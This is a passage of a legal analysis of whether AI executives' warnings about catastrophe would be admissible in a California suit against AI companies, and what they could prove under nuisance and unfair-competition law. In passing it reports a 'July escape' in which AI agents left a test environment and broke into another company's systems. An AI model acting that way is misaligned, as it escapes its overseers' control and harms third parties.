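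A company rarely authorizes an executive in writing to make damaging remarks on its behalf, but the authority can be implied. The court looks for it under the ordinary law of agency, which governs when one person's acts count as another's. The burden of proof is fairly light. The evidence must allow someone to conclude that the speaker had authority, but it does not have to convince the judge. The California Law Revision Commission's *Comparison of Evidence Code with Federal Rules* (2003), a staff memorandum for the state body that drafted the code, raised the possibility of a stricter standard but put off the question. The evidence of authority must itself be admissible, so a newspaper's description of someone as a company spokesman would not be enough.

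The most useful guide to whether executives' statements are admissible is *O'Mary v. Mitsubishi Electronics America, Inc.* (Sills, 1997), an age discrimination case in the California Court of Appeal. Mitsubishi laid off George O'Mary, a manager, in 1990. Earlier that year a vice-president, Herb Craft, had returned from a meeting with the company's president and told several of his own managers that the founder of Mitsubishi's American businesses had talked of getting rid of managers over 40 and replacing them with "younger, more aggressive managers", and that the president had agreed. The trial judge refused to let the jury hear this, calling it "hearsay of the worst order", and the company won. The appeal court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial.

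Sills dealt quickly with the founder, whose authority nobody disputed, and the president, whose title was enough. Craft, the vice-president, was a harder case. Sills accepted that a speaker's place in the hierarchy matters but declined to hold that a vice-president can make admissions for a company simply because of his title. A court should instead consider the speaker's usual authority, how the statement relates to it, and what the statement is supposed to prove. Vice-presidents normally pass company policy down to subordinates, and Craft had called his managers together in a company room on company time. Both facts supported treating his statement as the company's own.

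The older decisions that Sills reviewed make more sense if one asks whether the speaker's job included the subject he was talking about:

- A prune grower's manufacturing superintendent could not speak for the grower when he told a customer that some prunes were not "merchantable", because his job was preparing prunes, not selling them.
- A hospital internist could not speak for the hospital when he told a patient's sister that the patient had received too much anesthetic. He was not senior enough, and he had not been in the operating room.
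- The manager of a bathhouse could speak for it when he said that he had found a shower floor very slippery after a customer's fall.
- A store manager could speak for a retail chain when he described selling repossessed televisions as new as "company policy", at least until the chain produced evidence that he had no such authority.

The last two speakers were senior on site and were discussing what they managed. The superintendent is the exception, since he presumably knew more about the prunes than anyone in sales. California distinguishes knowledge from authority, which matters for the Google DeepMind paper.

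### The broader federal rule

A federal court would probably admit the superintendent's words. Rule 801(d)(2)(D) of the Federal Rules of Evidence admits a statement by a party's agent or employee about a matter within the scope of his job, if he made it while he held the job. The employer need not have authorized him to speak about it.

California nearly adopted a similar rule in the 1960s. The drafters illustrated it with a chauffeur who says after an accident that his boss panicked and grabbed the wheel. The draft would have let the injured person use this statement even though the chauffeur had no authority to make it for his boss. The drafters dropped the provision after a State Bar committee objected that employees' unauthorized statements are often damaging yet rest on faulty knowledge or on someone else's account. The California Law Revision Commission's staff reconsidered the subject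 in 2003, after two law professors had recommended the federal approach. The staff left the choice to the commissioners, noting that employees can be careless in emails but that excluding the emails might hide corporate wrongdoing. *Exceptions to the Hearsay Rule* (2026), which lists the code's current sections on admissions, includes no such provision.

The two rules will usually give the same answer for a chief executive, but they differ much more for researchers and engineers. If the companies succeeded in moving the case to federal court, they would face a more permissive rule on their employees' writings, though that rule would not help admit anything Altman or Musk said before the relevant company existed.

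### The warnings under the test

The table estimates how a California court would treat each warning if the plaintiffs offered it for its truth. No court has ruled on any of them.

| Warning | Speaker's authority | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, February and June 2015 | None, since OpenAI did not exist | Excluded, unless OpenAI later adopted it |
| Altman, October 2016 | Co-chairman of OpenAI, talking about his hobbies | Probably excluded |
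| Amodei, July 2023 and September 2025 | Chief executive, on his company's field | Admitted against Anthropic |
| Anthropic's S-1, November 2026 | The company's own document | Admitted against Anthropic |
| Musk, October 2014 | None, since his AI company did not exist | Excluded |
| Musk, April 2023 | Head of an AI company a few weeks old | Uncertain |
| Google DeepMind paper, April 2025 | Employees writing about their own work | Probably admitted if Google approved it |
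| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Chief executive, on the company's website | Admitted against Meta |

Awkwardly for the plaintiffs, their most dramatic quotations, about the end of the world and the demon, have the weakest connection to a defendant. The statements that are easiest to admit include an insurance disclosure and a list of concerns.

Amodei's statements are the exception, because they are both alarming and easy to attribute. Speaking about the risks of AI is part of the job of a chief executive whose company builds it. Anthropic could argue that the 25% figure was his personal view about the future of humanity and not a company position. That argument would be stronger if he had given the figure in private, but he gave it on stage at a news organization's conference. His Senate testimony is easier still to attribute to Anthropic, since he was describing the company's own research on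 biological weapons and asking Congress for legislation. Zuckerberg's essay raises even less doubt, because he signed it as chief executive, Meta published it, and he wrote of the concerns that "we" are addressing.

Altman's two statements from 2015 are not authorized admissions by OpenAI. He made them before the company launched that December, and a company cannot authorize anyone to speak for it before it exists. It also cannot supply that authority afterward. *Exception—Party's authorized admission*, a chapter in a guide for California lawyers, distinguishes authorized admissions, where the authority comes before the statement, from adopted ones, where the party endorses a statement that someone has already made.

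The 2015 remarks can therefore count as OpenAI's own statements only if OpenAI adopted them. The California Legislature's *Evidence Code Section 1221* (1965) requires that the party knew the content of the statement and showed, by words or conduct, that it adopted the statement or believed it. Making Altman chief executive would not be enough, because a board can appoint someone without endorsing everything he has written. The plaintiffs would need something like an OpenAI document that quoted the blog post with approval, or a statement Altman made as chief executive standing by it.

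It would be simpler for the plaintiffs to use later statements instead. Altman was running OpenAI when he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023. Someone else wrote the warning, but his signature is about as clear a sign as a court could want that he believed it, and warning about AI was within his authority by then. The plaintiffs could also use the open letter that OpenAI joined in 2026. If they rely on the 2015 remarks at trial, it will probably be as background.

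The plaintiffs could also call Altman as a witness. If he testified that AI was unlikely to end the world, section 1235 would let them use his 2015 remark as an inconsistent statement, provided they followed the procedure for confronting him with it. The remark would then be evidence that what he said in 2015 was true, as well as a reason to distrust his testimony. The plaintiffs would not have to show that he was authorized to speak for anyone in 2015, because the exception covers a witness's own earlier statements regardless of whom he was speaking for.

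His 2016 remark about preparing for survival is a closer case, because OpenAI existed by then and he was its co-chairman. But he was telling people from another startup about his hobbies and his gas masks, clearly not at OpenAI's request. The OpenAI of 2016 was also the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The other OpenAI defendant, OpenAI Group PBC, did not yet exist.

Musk's 2014 "demon" remark has the same timing problem as Altman's early ones, and the corporate structure complicates it further. He was already chief executive of SpaceX, but the defendants are the entities that make up its AI division, and they descend from a company he founded in 2023. The plaintiffs could cite *O'Mary*, where the court admitted a founder's words against the American subsidiary because he spoke for the Japanese parent, which could dictate the subsidiary's policy. That argument would help with a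 recent statement by Musk about SpaceX's AI. But in 2014 SpaceX made rockets and had no AI policy to dictate, so his remark can hardly have been a statement of one.

A judge could reasonably rule either way on whether Musk's April 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson counts as the SpaceX entities' own statement. Musk had just set up xAI by then, so he could have been speaking for it, and as its founder he needed nobody's permission. It is less clear that he was, because he talked about AI generally and called for regulation, as he had for years. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the SpaceX entities are responsible for what xAI's founder said before SpaceX bought it.

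California's narrower rule matters most for the Google DeepMind paper. Its writers were employees, and Google could compare them to the prune superintendent by arguing that their job was to do research, not to state the company's position. The plaintiffs could reasonably reply that publishing is part of a researcher's job, while talking to customers was not part of the superintendent's. Sills also discussed a construction superintendent whose letter praising a painter's work counted against the general contractor because approving such work was one of his duties. It made no difference whether he had authority to write that particular letter.

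Google's own procedures may settle whether the paper counts as the company's statement. If managers or lawyers reviewed the paper before it appeared, the plaintiffs could argue that Google had authorized or adopted it. According to Midpage's summary of *In re Automobile Antitrust Cases*, a court treated the minutes of a trade association meeting as Ford Canada's adopted statements because the company's lawyer had revised and approved them. The plaintiffs would need to ask Google for the records of any such review. They would also need to find out which Google company employed the researchers, because the defendant is Google LLC.

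Meta's Alexandr Wang raises a similar question, but he holds a higher rank. His November warning was about superintelligence, which is what he works on as chief AI officer. Meta could argue that he was posting his own opinion on X in response to another company's announcement. That argument would not be very convincing given his seniority and his closeness to the subject, but *O'Mary* does not make his warning automatically admissible as Meta's own statement.

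### One company's words against another

Even an easily admitted statement may be usable only against the company that made it. Amodei has authority to speak for Anthropic but not for Google. When evidence is admissible against one party or for one purpose but not another, Section 355 requires the court to restrict it to its proper scope if the affected party asks.

This undermines the opening by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs, which refers to "Defendants" as though all five groups had spoken together. Meta could ask the court to disregard Amodei's 25% when deciding whether Meta's systems are dangerous. The case against Meta would then have to rest on experts and Meta's own much milder statements.

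The plaintiffs could try to get around this with section 1223, which admits one conspirator's statements against the others. They would need to show a conspiracy to commit a crime or civil wrong, and that the speaker made the statement to further it. The second requirement would be hard to meet, because telling the public that a technology might kill everyone seems unlikely to further a plan to build it.

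The separation may be less strict in practice because a judge, not a jury, decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law. The same judge who considers Amodei's estimate in Anthropic's case must ignore it in Meta's. Judges routinely do this, though nobody can check how well they succeed.

### News reports and recordings

A newspaper article quoting Altman contains two layers of hearsay. The first is what he said on stage, and the second is the journalist's printed statement that he said it, which the plaintiffs would be offering to prove that he did. Under section 1201, layered hearsay is admissible only if each layer has its own exception. If Altman had authority to speak for OpenAI, an exception would cover his statement but not the journalist's, because the journalist does not speak for OpenAI.

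*O'Mary* shows how a court works through the layers. Robert Jones, one of the managers in the conference room, described the meeting in a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before trial. The deposition was the outermost layer, and it was admitted because Jones had died before the case was heard and could not testify. The next layer, Craft's account to his managers, was admitted as an authorized admission. The innermost layer was the words of the founder and the president, who both had authority to speak. If any of the three layers had been inadmissible, the jury could not have heard the founder's remark through Jones's deposition.

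The plaintiffs would therefore need to replace most of the sources in their footnotes before trial. The differing versions of Altman's 2015 remark are the kind of error the rule is meant to prevent.

Most of these problems are easy to fix. A video adds no layer of hearsay because it isn't a person's account of what was said, though someone has to show that the recording is genuine. The plaintiffs should be able to get recordings of Amodei's conference interview and Musk's appearance on Fox News. They could use the official transcript of the Senate testimony, by analogy with the transcript of an earlier trial. The official comment on section 1201 gives a trial transcript as an acceptable outer layer of hearsay. They can offer the DeepMind paper itself instead of *Fortune*'s story about it.

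If no recording exists, someone who was present can testify to what he heard. Mike Curtis, who interviewed Altman on stage in June 2015, could do this, as could Tad Friend for the 2016 conversation he described in the *New Yorker*. The companies could cross-examine either man about his memory. The plaintiffs could also depose the executives and ask each whether he said the words. They are unlikely to deny remarks that millions of people have read.

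### What a company can say in reply

An admission of this kind is evidence that the company can rebut. OpenAI could call experts to testify that Altman was wrong, and Altman could testify that he was joking or has changed his mind. Anthropic could call Amodei to explain his 25% estimate, though section 1203 would not let its lawyers cross-examine their own chief executive.

If the plaintiffs introduce only part of a statement or conversation, section 356 also lets the companies bring out the rest of it on the same subject, along with anything else needed to understand it. Anthropic could therefore add the 75% chance that things go well, and OpenAI could add that Altman also gave an engineered virus and nuclear war as reasons for preparing. But a judge might exclude Altman's 2015 comments on nuclear power stations, for example, as a different subject.

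A judicial admission is harder for the company to take back. It is a formal concession within the lawsuit, usually made in a defendant's answer to the complaint or in a stipulation (an agreement between the parties about a fact). The other side then does not have to prove the point, and the company may not offer evidence against it. A court can sometimes let a party withdraw a judicial admission, but the party has to ask.

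The California Court of Appeal's *Bowser v. Ford Motor Company* (2022) involved both kinds of admission. A couple sued Ford over a truck whose diesel engine kept failing. Ford stipulated that it was liable under California's consumer warranty law, which settled that question. It continued to fight the couple's fraud claim, which they supported with internal emails and presentations about the engine's defects. Those documents were only evidence, so Ford could still argue about what they meant.

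None of the quoted warnings is a judicial admission. Even the S-1 is a statement to a federal regulator, not a concession in a San Francisco court. The companies' lawyers will presumably concede very little when they respond to the complaint. Anthropic might admit that Amodei gave the 25% figure but deny that the figure is right. The plaintiffs would then not need a recording to prove he said it, but the parties would still dispute whether the figure is right.

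An employee's formal admissions also do not automatically bind his employer. In *Inzunza v. Naranjo* (2023), as described by the law firm WSHB, a family sued a truck driver and his employer over a death. The trial court treated the driver as having admitted certain facts and barred the employer from contesting them. The appeal court reversed the judgment because those admissions did not bind the employer. The AI executives are not defendants, so the plaintiffs cannot obtain admissions from them as parties to use against the companies.

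### Warnings as proof of knowledge

The plaintiffs can avoid much of this if they offer a warning for some purpose other than proving it true. A statement is hearsay only if a party offers it to prove what it asserts. Suppose a shopkeeper tells his assistant that the stairs are rotten, and a customer then falls through them. The customer can use the remark to show that the shopkeeper knew of a possible danger. To prove that the stairs were rotten, the customer needs either an exception to the hearsay rule or other evidence, such as a carpenter's testimony.

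Likewise, an executive who warns that AI could destroy civilization has evidently thought of the possibility, whether or not he is right. If a company's lawyers object that the warning is still hearsay because it is being used to prove what he believes, the plaintiffs can turn to section 1250, a separate exception for statements about a speaker's own state of mind. Proving the executives' beliefs suits the plaintiffs' case because they accuse the companies of knowingly creating a catastrophic risk.

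Remarks made before a company was founded could still help show what it knew. Altman did not speak for OpenAI in February 2015, but he helped to found it ten months later and now runs it. The plaintiffs could argue that he already knew of the danger when he helped to found the company, and that a chief executive's knowledge counts as the company's. The argument is weaker for Musk's 2014 remark, which came more than eight years before he founded xAI, but the plaintiffs hardly need it because he has repeated the warning so often.

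In *Bowser*, a couple suing Ford used the company's emails to show that it knew fuel injectors and other parts were failing at excessive rates. Ford objected that the emails were hearsay but lost at trial and again on appeal, where the California Court of Appeal found no prejudicial error. *Evidence Case Update* (Simons 2023), a California appeal judge's survey of recent decisions, lists the case under authorized admissions, so the case also bears on when employees speak for a company. The comparison is imperfect because Ford's employees were writing about engines that had already failed, while most of the AI warnings concern events that have not happened.

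Using a warning to prove knowledge has two limits. First, the plaintiffs must still prove that the executive said the words, so a newspaper quotation needs the same additional proof as before. Second, under section 355 the court can restrict the warning to that purpose. The plaintiffs would then have to prove the danger by other means, because a company cannot know of a danger that does not exist. If Altman's 2015 remark is admissible only to show what he believed, they will need experts, test results or the incidents of 2026 to show that he was right.

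## What the warnings could prove under California law

Even if a judge admits a warning as evidence against the company that gave it, the plaintiffs must connect it to something they are legally required to prove. The Unfair Competition Law gives them little to connect it to, because it forbids "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices without listing any. To define what is unlawful, it "borrows" violations of other laws, as the California Supreme Court put it in *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Company* (1999).

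The nonprofits mainly want to borrow the law of public nuisance.

### The elements of public nuisance

California's *Civil Code section 3479* defines a nuisance as anything that harms health, offends the senses or obstructs the use of property, if it keeps people from comfortably enjoying their lives or property. Under *Section 3480* (2022), a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some suffer more than others.

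Courts have narrowed these definitions, which would otherwise cover a good deal of ordinary life. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), a case about lead paint, the California Court of Appeal required proof of five things:

1. The conduct interferes with a right that the public shares.
2. The interference is substantial, meaning that it causes significant harm.
3. It is unreasonable, meaning that the gravity of the harm outweighs the social usefulness of the conduct.
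4. The defendant knowingly created the interference or helped to create it.
5. The defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it.

Human extinction would affect everyone, so the requirement of a public right is not an obstacle for warnings about it. The requirement is harder to meet for the hacking incidents, because each victim owns its own computers and the companies could argue that many private injuries do not add up to a public one. The paint companies made this argument about private homes, but the Court of Appeal rejected it, reasoning that housing is a community resource like water or electricity. A judge who found that reasoning persuasive might apply it to the networks that hospitals and governments depend on.

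### The special injury rule

Private plaintiffs must also show a special injury. Under section 3493 of the Civil Code, a private person may sue over a public nuisance only "if it is specially injurious to himself, but not otherwise". Traditionally the injury has to differ in kind from everyone else's. A fisherman can sue over an oil spill that ruins his catch, but someone who misses the clean beach cannot. The rule fits a claim about human extinction badly, because extinction would injure the four nonprofits in the same way as everyone else. An executive's warning that AI endangers all of humanity is, if anything, evidence against a special injury.

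Government lawyers do not have this problem, because California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 731* (2010) lets district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys sue over a public nuisance in the name of the people of California.

It is unclear whether the special injury rule still applies when a private plaintiff borrows nuisance law as the basis for a UCL claim. The nonprofits can argue that they are suing for unfair competition, and that the UCL has its own rule about who may sue, which requires a loss of money or property. In 1998 the California Supreme Court let a private corporation sue a store chain under the UCL for allegedly selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute the corporation borrowed gave private parties no right to sue. Voters tightened the UCL's standing rule in 2004 but still allowed plaintiffs to borrow other laws.

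The companies can answer with *Cel-Tech*, in which the California Supreme Court said that a plaintiff may not use the UCL to "plead around" another law that bars the claim. The phrase "but not otherwise" in section 3493 sounds like such a bar, but the court distinguished laws that bar a claim from laws that merely fail to allow it. Section 3493 only limits who can sue over a nuisance and does not permit anyone to create one. The plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument, though a judge might worry that section 3493 would have little effect if anyone suing a business could avoid it by using the UCL.

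The plaintiffs could also draw on criminal law. The Civil Code lists prosecution first among the remedies for a public nuisance (2009), and a prosecutor does not have to prove a special injury.

### The lead-paint case

*ConAgra* is the most useful precedent for the nonprofits because the outcome depended on what companies knew about a danger and what they did despite knowing it. Ten California cities and counties sued three paint companies on the public's behalf, seeking money to make old homes safe. The United States had banned lead paint in 1978, but it was still on walls, doors and window frames, where it crumbled into dust that young children swallowed. Lead causes irreversible brain damage. When the case reached trial in 2013, thirteen years after it began, more than 17,000 California children had blood lead levels above the threshold federal officials used to identify the most exposed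 children.

The companies were Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries (formerly National Lead) and ConAgra, which had succeeded a West Coast paint maker called Fuller. They argued that nobody in the early 1900s could have known what scientists later learned about very small doses. The Court of Appeal agreed that the plaintiffs had to prove actual knowledge, not just that a company *should* have known of the hazard. But the plaintiffs could prove it with circumstantial evidence that the company *must* have known.

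Much of that evidence came from the industry itself:

- In 1900, Sherwin-Williams's internal magazine called white lead "a deadly cumulative poison" and noted that the paint tended to crumble.
- In 1910, a lawyer for nearly all the leading paint manufacturers attended a congressional hearing on a bill to put a skull and crossbones on white lead. He objected that the label would frighten customers.
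- In 1914, an official of the manufacturers' association published a speech in which he described lead dust in a room as very dangerous to the people living there.
- In the 1930s, the Lead Industries Association told its members that paint on toys, cradles and woodwork frequently poisoned children. At a 1937 conference on lead poisoning, its head asked the audience not to discuss what they had learned.

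Only the magazine was a company's internal document. Against Fuller, the court relied mainly on the hearing, the speech and the association's information. It reasoned that an industry leader must have known about a serious hazard that was common knowledge in the industry. The companies did not have to understand exactly how the lead got into a child's body, as long as they knew that lead paint inside homes posed a significant risk to children.

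The court held the companies liable for promoting lead paint for the insides of homes; knowledge alone would not have been enough. It considered this promotion far worse than making a defective product or failing to warn about one. In 1929, for instance, National Lead published a paint book for children in which its mascot, the Dutch Boy, promised in verse that his lead would make their playroom shine.

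The companies also argued that painters, architects and neglectful owners were to blame for the present hazard. The court held that a cause can be a "substantial factor" even if it is a very minor force, and that people who had followed the companies' advice did not break the chain of causation. But the plaintiffs had no evidence that the companies promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950, and the court refused to assume that old advertisements still influenced paint sales decades later, so it reversed the part of the judgment covering homes built after 1950.

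The trial judge had ordered the three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspections, education and repairs. Each was responsible for the whole amount, and any money left after four years would go back to them. The judge found two other companies, ARCO and DuPont, not liable. After the appeal, the trial court had to recalculate the sum to exclude the newer homes.

Neltner (2017) later added to *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* that the California Supreme Court had declined to hear the companies' appeal. ConAgra (2018) then petitioned the US Supreme Court, objecting that California had imposed massive liability without proof that the companies had caused any identifiable injury. That court also declined to hear the case, and the three companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

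The decision departed from the appellate courts of every other jurisdiction that had considered the issue, according to Zeman (2017) in *Lead Paint As A Public Nuisance In California*. A trial judge in San Francisco must still follow it unless another California appeal court has disagreed.

### How far the comparison holds

The nonprofits have better evidence of what the defendants were thinking than the cities and counties had in *ConAgra*. The court in that case had to infer Fuller's knowledge from a hearing held a century earlier, while Amodei himself explained the danger of biological weapons to a Senate subcommittee.

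*ConAgra* also helps the plaintiffs against the defendants that have said least. The plaintiffs could offer Amodei's warnings to show that Meta had heard about the danger, though not as evidence against Meta that AI is dangerous. The trial judge in the paint case said an 1878 medical article might be admissible for a similar purpose, to show "notice", if the plaintiffs proved that a company knew of it. Zuckerberg has complained in print about how many predictions of doom he hears from other AI developers, so Meta can hardly claim to have been unaware of the warnings. The plaintiffs could make the same argument about Google and SpaceX, since both are leaders in an industry where the warnings are common knowledge.

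"Knowledge" means something different in the two cases. Other evidence had already proved that lead was a poison, and doctors had described poisoned children by 1904. Sherwin-Williams's statement in its magazine showed that the company knew of the danger. The AI executives have mostly expressed beliefs about something that has not happened, so there are no medical records to check those beliefs against. The July escape is good evidence that AI agents can get out of a test environment and break into another company's systems, but it falls far short of showing that AI will kill everyone.

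The paint companies in *ConAgra* promoted lead paint for indoor use while keeping quiet about its danger, whereas AI executives have often spoken publicly about the dangers of their products. That openness would matter a great deal in a fraud case but may matter less here, because liability in *ConAgra* did not rest on a failure to warn. A warning is therefore probably not a complete defense. Warnings protect people who can avoid a danger by choosing another product, but avoiding chatbots would not protect anyone from an engineered pandemic.

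The AI companies' conduct is also harder to fit into the precedent. The Court of Appeal distinguished the paint makers from gun manufacturers in an earlier case, who had not promoted their products for a dangerous use. The AI companies likewise do not advertise their models for hacking or making weapons, so the plaintiffs would have to argue that building a more capable system is itself the hazardous act, whatever the company says the system is for. That argument is reasonable for a system that may act without anyone's instructions, but it extends the decision considerably.

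The largest difference is timing. Lead had already poisoned children, and the order in *ConAgra* required companies to clean up an existing hazard, whereas the nonprofits want a court to prevent a future one. The paint companies relied on *Helix Land Co. v. City of San Diego* (1978), in which a landowner said the city's flood-control decisions had put its land at greater risk. The land had not been damaged, and the landowner lost because it had not alleged that any future nuisance was "either probable or imminent". A plaintiff can therefore sue before the harm occurs, but has to show that the harm is more than possible.

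Older courts were even more cautious about preventive orders. The Court of Appeal reviewed some of their decisions when it considered whether the paint companies had a right to a jury. In 1834 an English judge refused to stop a plan to drain lowlands with steam engines instead of windmills, although opponents feared that the faster flow would damage the riverbanks. He was reluctant to forbid something that was not harmful in itself but might be in some circumstances. AI research fits this description well, so the comparison with the steam engine is unfavorable to the plaintiffs.

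A New York court set a standard more favorable to plaintiffs in 1837, in a dispute over a railway bridge. It said that if the feared injury is great, and so imminent that "no prudent person would think of incurring it", a court should not refuse to help just because the injury might never happen. The executives' warnings bear directly on how great the injury would be, but are less helpful on whether a prudent person would take the risk, because the executives are taking it themselves.

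### The "unfair" route

If the nuisance claim fails, the plaintiffs can still argue that the companies' conduct is unfair, but the legal meaning of "unfair" is unsettled. Kramer (1999) wrote in *California's New Definition of Unfair Competition* that the word had offered plaintiffs' lawyers "seemingly limitless vistas" until *Cel-Tech*.

In *Cel-Tech*, the mobile phone company L.A. Cellular sold handsets at a loss because each new subscriber was worth about $1,500 to it. Shops that sold only handsets could not compete. A California statute forbids selling below cost for the purpose of injuring competitors, but L.A. Cellular had no such purpose and so did not violate the statute. The California Supreme Court held that its conduct might still be unfair. But the court said that courts could not "simply impose their own notions of the day" about fairness, and it called lower courts' definitions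 of unfairness "too amorphous". For suits between competitors, it limited unfairness to conduct that threatens competition in much the way an antitrust violation does.

The court left open what the word means when the plaintiff is not a competitor. A few years later the law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *California Antitrust & Unfair Competition Law*, described many courts as still grappling with the question, and California's appeal courts have never settled on one answer. The warnings would matter more under some of the tests than others:

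| Test for "unfair" | What a court considers | How the warnings would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Whether the harm to the victim outweighs the usefulness of the conduct | Evidence of how grave the harm could be |
| Ethical | Whether the conduct offends public policy, is immoral or unscrupulous, or substantially injures consumers | Evidence that executives went ahead despite their own fears |
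| Tethered | Whether the conduct violates a policy found in a particular constitutional provision, statute or regulation | Almost none, since an executive cannot supply the policy |
| Federal Trade Commission | Whether consumers suffer a substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Evidence of grave harm, though not of injury to consumers so far |

The ethical test would suit the plaintiffs best. Someone who thinks his work may kill everyone and does it anyway could arguably be called "unscrupulous", and even Altman's early remarks would help to show what he believed. But this is one of the two definitions that the court in *Cel-Tech* called too amorphous, so a judge would take a risk by basing such a large order on it. The other was the balancing test, which some appeal courts still use in consumer cases. Under the tethered test, the plaintiffs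 would again have to tie their claim to a law, most obviously nuisance.

Under either route, the companies would have a defense if a statute clearly permitted their conduct. For nuisance, Civil Code section 3482 protects anything done under the "express authority" of a statute. A statute does not permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it. The court in *Cel-Tech* noted, for example, that the statute defining robbery does not make murder lawful. A law that only required AI developers to publish safety plans would probably not protect them, since it would regulate their work without authorizing the harm.

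### What the warnings do and do not prove

The executives' statements are good evidence for what the plaintiffs need to show about belief or expectation, but they help much less with questions of cause and effect or of law.

| What the plaintiffs want to show | Help from the warnings | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The company knew of a risk | Strong | Other evidence that the risk is real |
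| The harm was foreseeable | Strong, especially for biological weapons | Little |
| The harm would be serious | Strong | How likely it is |
| Nobody has a reliable way to prevent it | Moderate | Technical evidence about existing safeguards |
| The company's conduct causes the harm | Weak | Logs, investigations and experts |
| Research toward superintelligence is illegal | None | A law that forbids it, or a finding of nuisance |
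| A company's next model would cause harm | Weak | Tests of that model or its predecessors |

Foreseeability matters most in cases of misuse. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a virus, the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. But a criminal's act does not necessarily excuse a developer that could have foreseen it, and Amodei described this kind of attack to the Senate subcommittee in some detail.

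On prevention, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs claim that the companies "know there is no reliable method" to control their systems. Hetzscholdt reports that the complaint also cites acknowledgments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that they poorly understand much of what happens inside their models. These technical admissions are more useful for this claim than famous warnings such as "summoning the demon." But the companies do not go as far as saying that control is impossible, and a company could accept that it has no perfect method while insisting that its imperfect ones are good enough for its next release.

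The warnings are weakest as evidence about that next release. Amodei's 25% refers to the future of AI as a whole, across every developer and country and over an unstated period. Even if a judge fully accepted the figure, it would not show that Anthropic's next model had a 25% chance of causing a disaster, or that the model would add noticeably to the total risk. The danger might come from a competitor's system or from one that Anthropic builds years later. "Substantial factor" is a lenient test, but it still requires a contribution that is more than "negligible or theoretical", and the Court of Appeal applied the causation requirement strictly enough to exclude every home built after 1950.

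Evidence about particular models would be much better. Before releasing a powerful model, developers usually test whether it can help make weapons, break into computers or evade supervision. A judge could learn something from the results about what the next version could do, and the plaintiffs could compare them with what the same company's model did in July. Zuckerberg's account is also more useful than most warnings because he explains how recursive self-improvement could produce one dominant superintelligence. The plaintiffs could ask an expert whether Meta's own plans would start that process.

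### From knowing to acting unreasonably

The plaintiffs' central inference is that a company acts unlawfully if it keeps developing a product it knows could cause a catastrophe. Matthew Platkin, their lead lawyer, said in a Public Citizen message that sommer (2026) reposted that a company that knowingly develops and releases a product that is "unsafe in any respect" is doing something "patently illegal".

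Knowing that a product is dangerous can't be enough, as a general rule of law, for a court to stop its production. If it were, courts would have to close car factories, because carmakers know that people will die in their vehicles every year. Manufacturers of ladders, alcohol and chainsaws know something similar. Their knowledge is firmer than the AI executives'. In *Cel-Tech*, the California Supreme Court drew on a definition under which a person acts "knowingly" when practically certain that a result will follow. A large carmaker is practically certain of some deaths, while Amodei thinks a very bad outcome is less likely than not.

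*ConAgra* does not go as far as Platkin either. Quoting an older decision, the Court of Appeal noted that almost all human activity involves some risk, and that judges have considerable discretion in deciding which dangers are serious enough to stop. The plaintiffs therefore also need to show that the benefits of building more capable AI now do not justify the danger, because continuing is unreasonable in the legal sense only if that is true.

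The executives' warnings do not prove that AI's likely harm outweighs its benefits, and many of the same people have said the opposite. Amodei thinks a good outcome is three times as likely as a terrible one, and Musk has said that the likely good outweighs the bad. The rules of evidence give the plaintiffs an advantage. They can use an executive's stated fears against his company as party admissions, but the company generally cannot use his past optimistic statements to prove that AI will be beneficial, unless they complete a statement the plaintiffs have introduced. The advantage is small because the companies can call scientists and economists to testify about the benefits.

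The plaintiffs could strengthen their case by being careful about which benefits count. Their first order would leave today's models on the market, so a judge should weigh only the benefits that more capable models would add. An expert in the paint case testified that suitable substitutes for white lead had been available, which left little reason to use it in a nursery. Existing AI can substitute for future AI in many ordinary tasks, such as drafting letters, but not for a system that could cure a disease today's models cannot, and the companies would certainly raise that point.

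They would also say that society routinely accepts known risks in exchange for benefits. Hetzscholdt's examples of aircraft and medicines are fair, but in both industries a regulator has to approve the product before the public is exposed to it. AI developers mostly make that decision themselves. In the message that sommer reposted, Public Citizen said the companies should have to pause "until enforceable safety standards are in place". That position is more modest than Platkin's and more persuasive. It implies that the risk may be worth taking, but that the companies taking it should not be the only ones to decide. The companies could fairly reply that many lawful industries operate without advance approval, and that legislators decide which ones need it.

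The law can let carmakers sell a dangerous product partly because they can pay for the harm afterward, through insurance or damages. An AI company might be unable to do the same. According to the plaintiffs' paraphrase of Anthropic's S-1 securities filing, a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. If that is true, a court that waited for the harm could not make the company pay for it, which is a traditional reason for granting an injunction. This disclosure may therefore do more than the other nine warnings to explain why a judge should act early, though it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

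## How much weight a forecast of catastrophe carries

The plaintiffs quote only one estimate of the probability of catastrophe, the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave at a conference. A judge could admit it against Anthropic and still give it almost no weight, because admitting a statement under the hearsay rules only means agreeing to consider it and doesn't establish that the forecast is reliable.

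### The rules on opinion

Under Section 702 of the California Evidence Code, an ordinary witness may testify only about what he personally knows. Section 800, in *Expert And Other Opinion Testimony Generally* (2007), lets him give an opinion if it is rationally based on what he perceived and helps the court understand his testimony. A pedestrian might say that a car was going too fast, but not that its brakes would have failed within a year.

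Experts have more freedom, because section 801 lets them give opinions on subjects beyond common experience if they rely on the kind of material that an expert in the field can reasonably use. Under section 802, the judge may question an expert about the basis for an opinion before allowing it. If the other side objects, section 803 requires the judge to exclude an opinion that rests in significant part on improper material. According to the official comments in Ford Motor Company's filing, a doctor may rely on what a patient says about an illness, but an expert on car accidents may not rely on bystanders' statements to work out where two cars collided.

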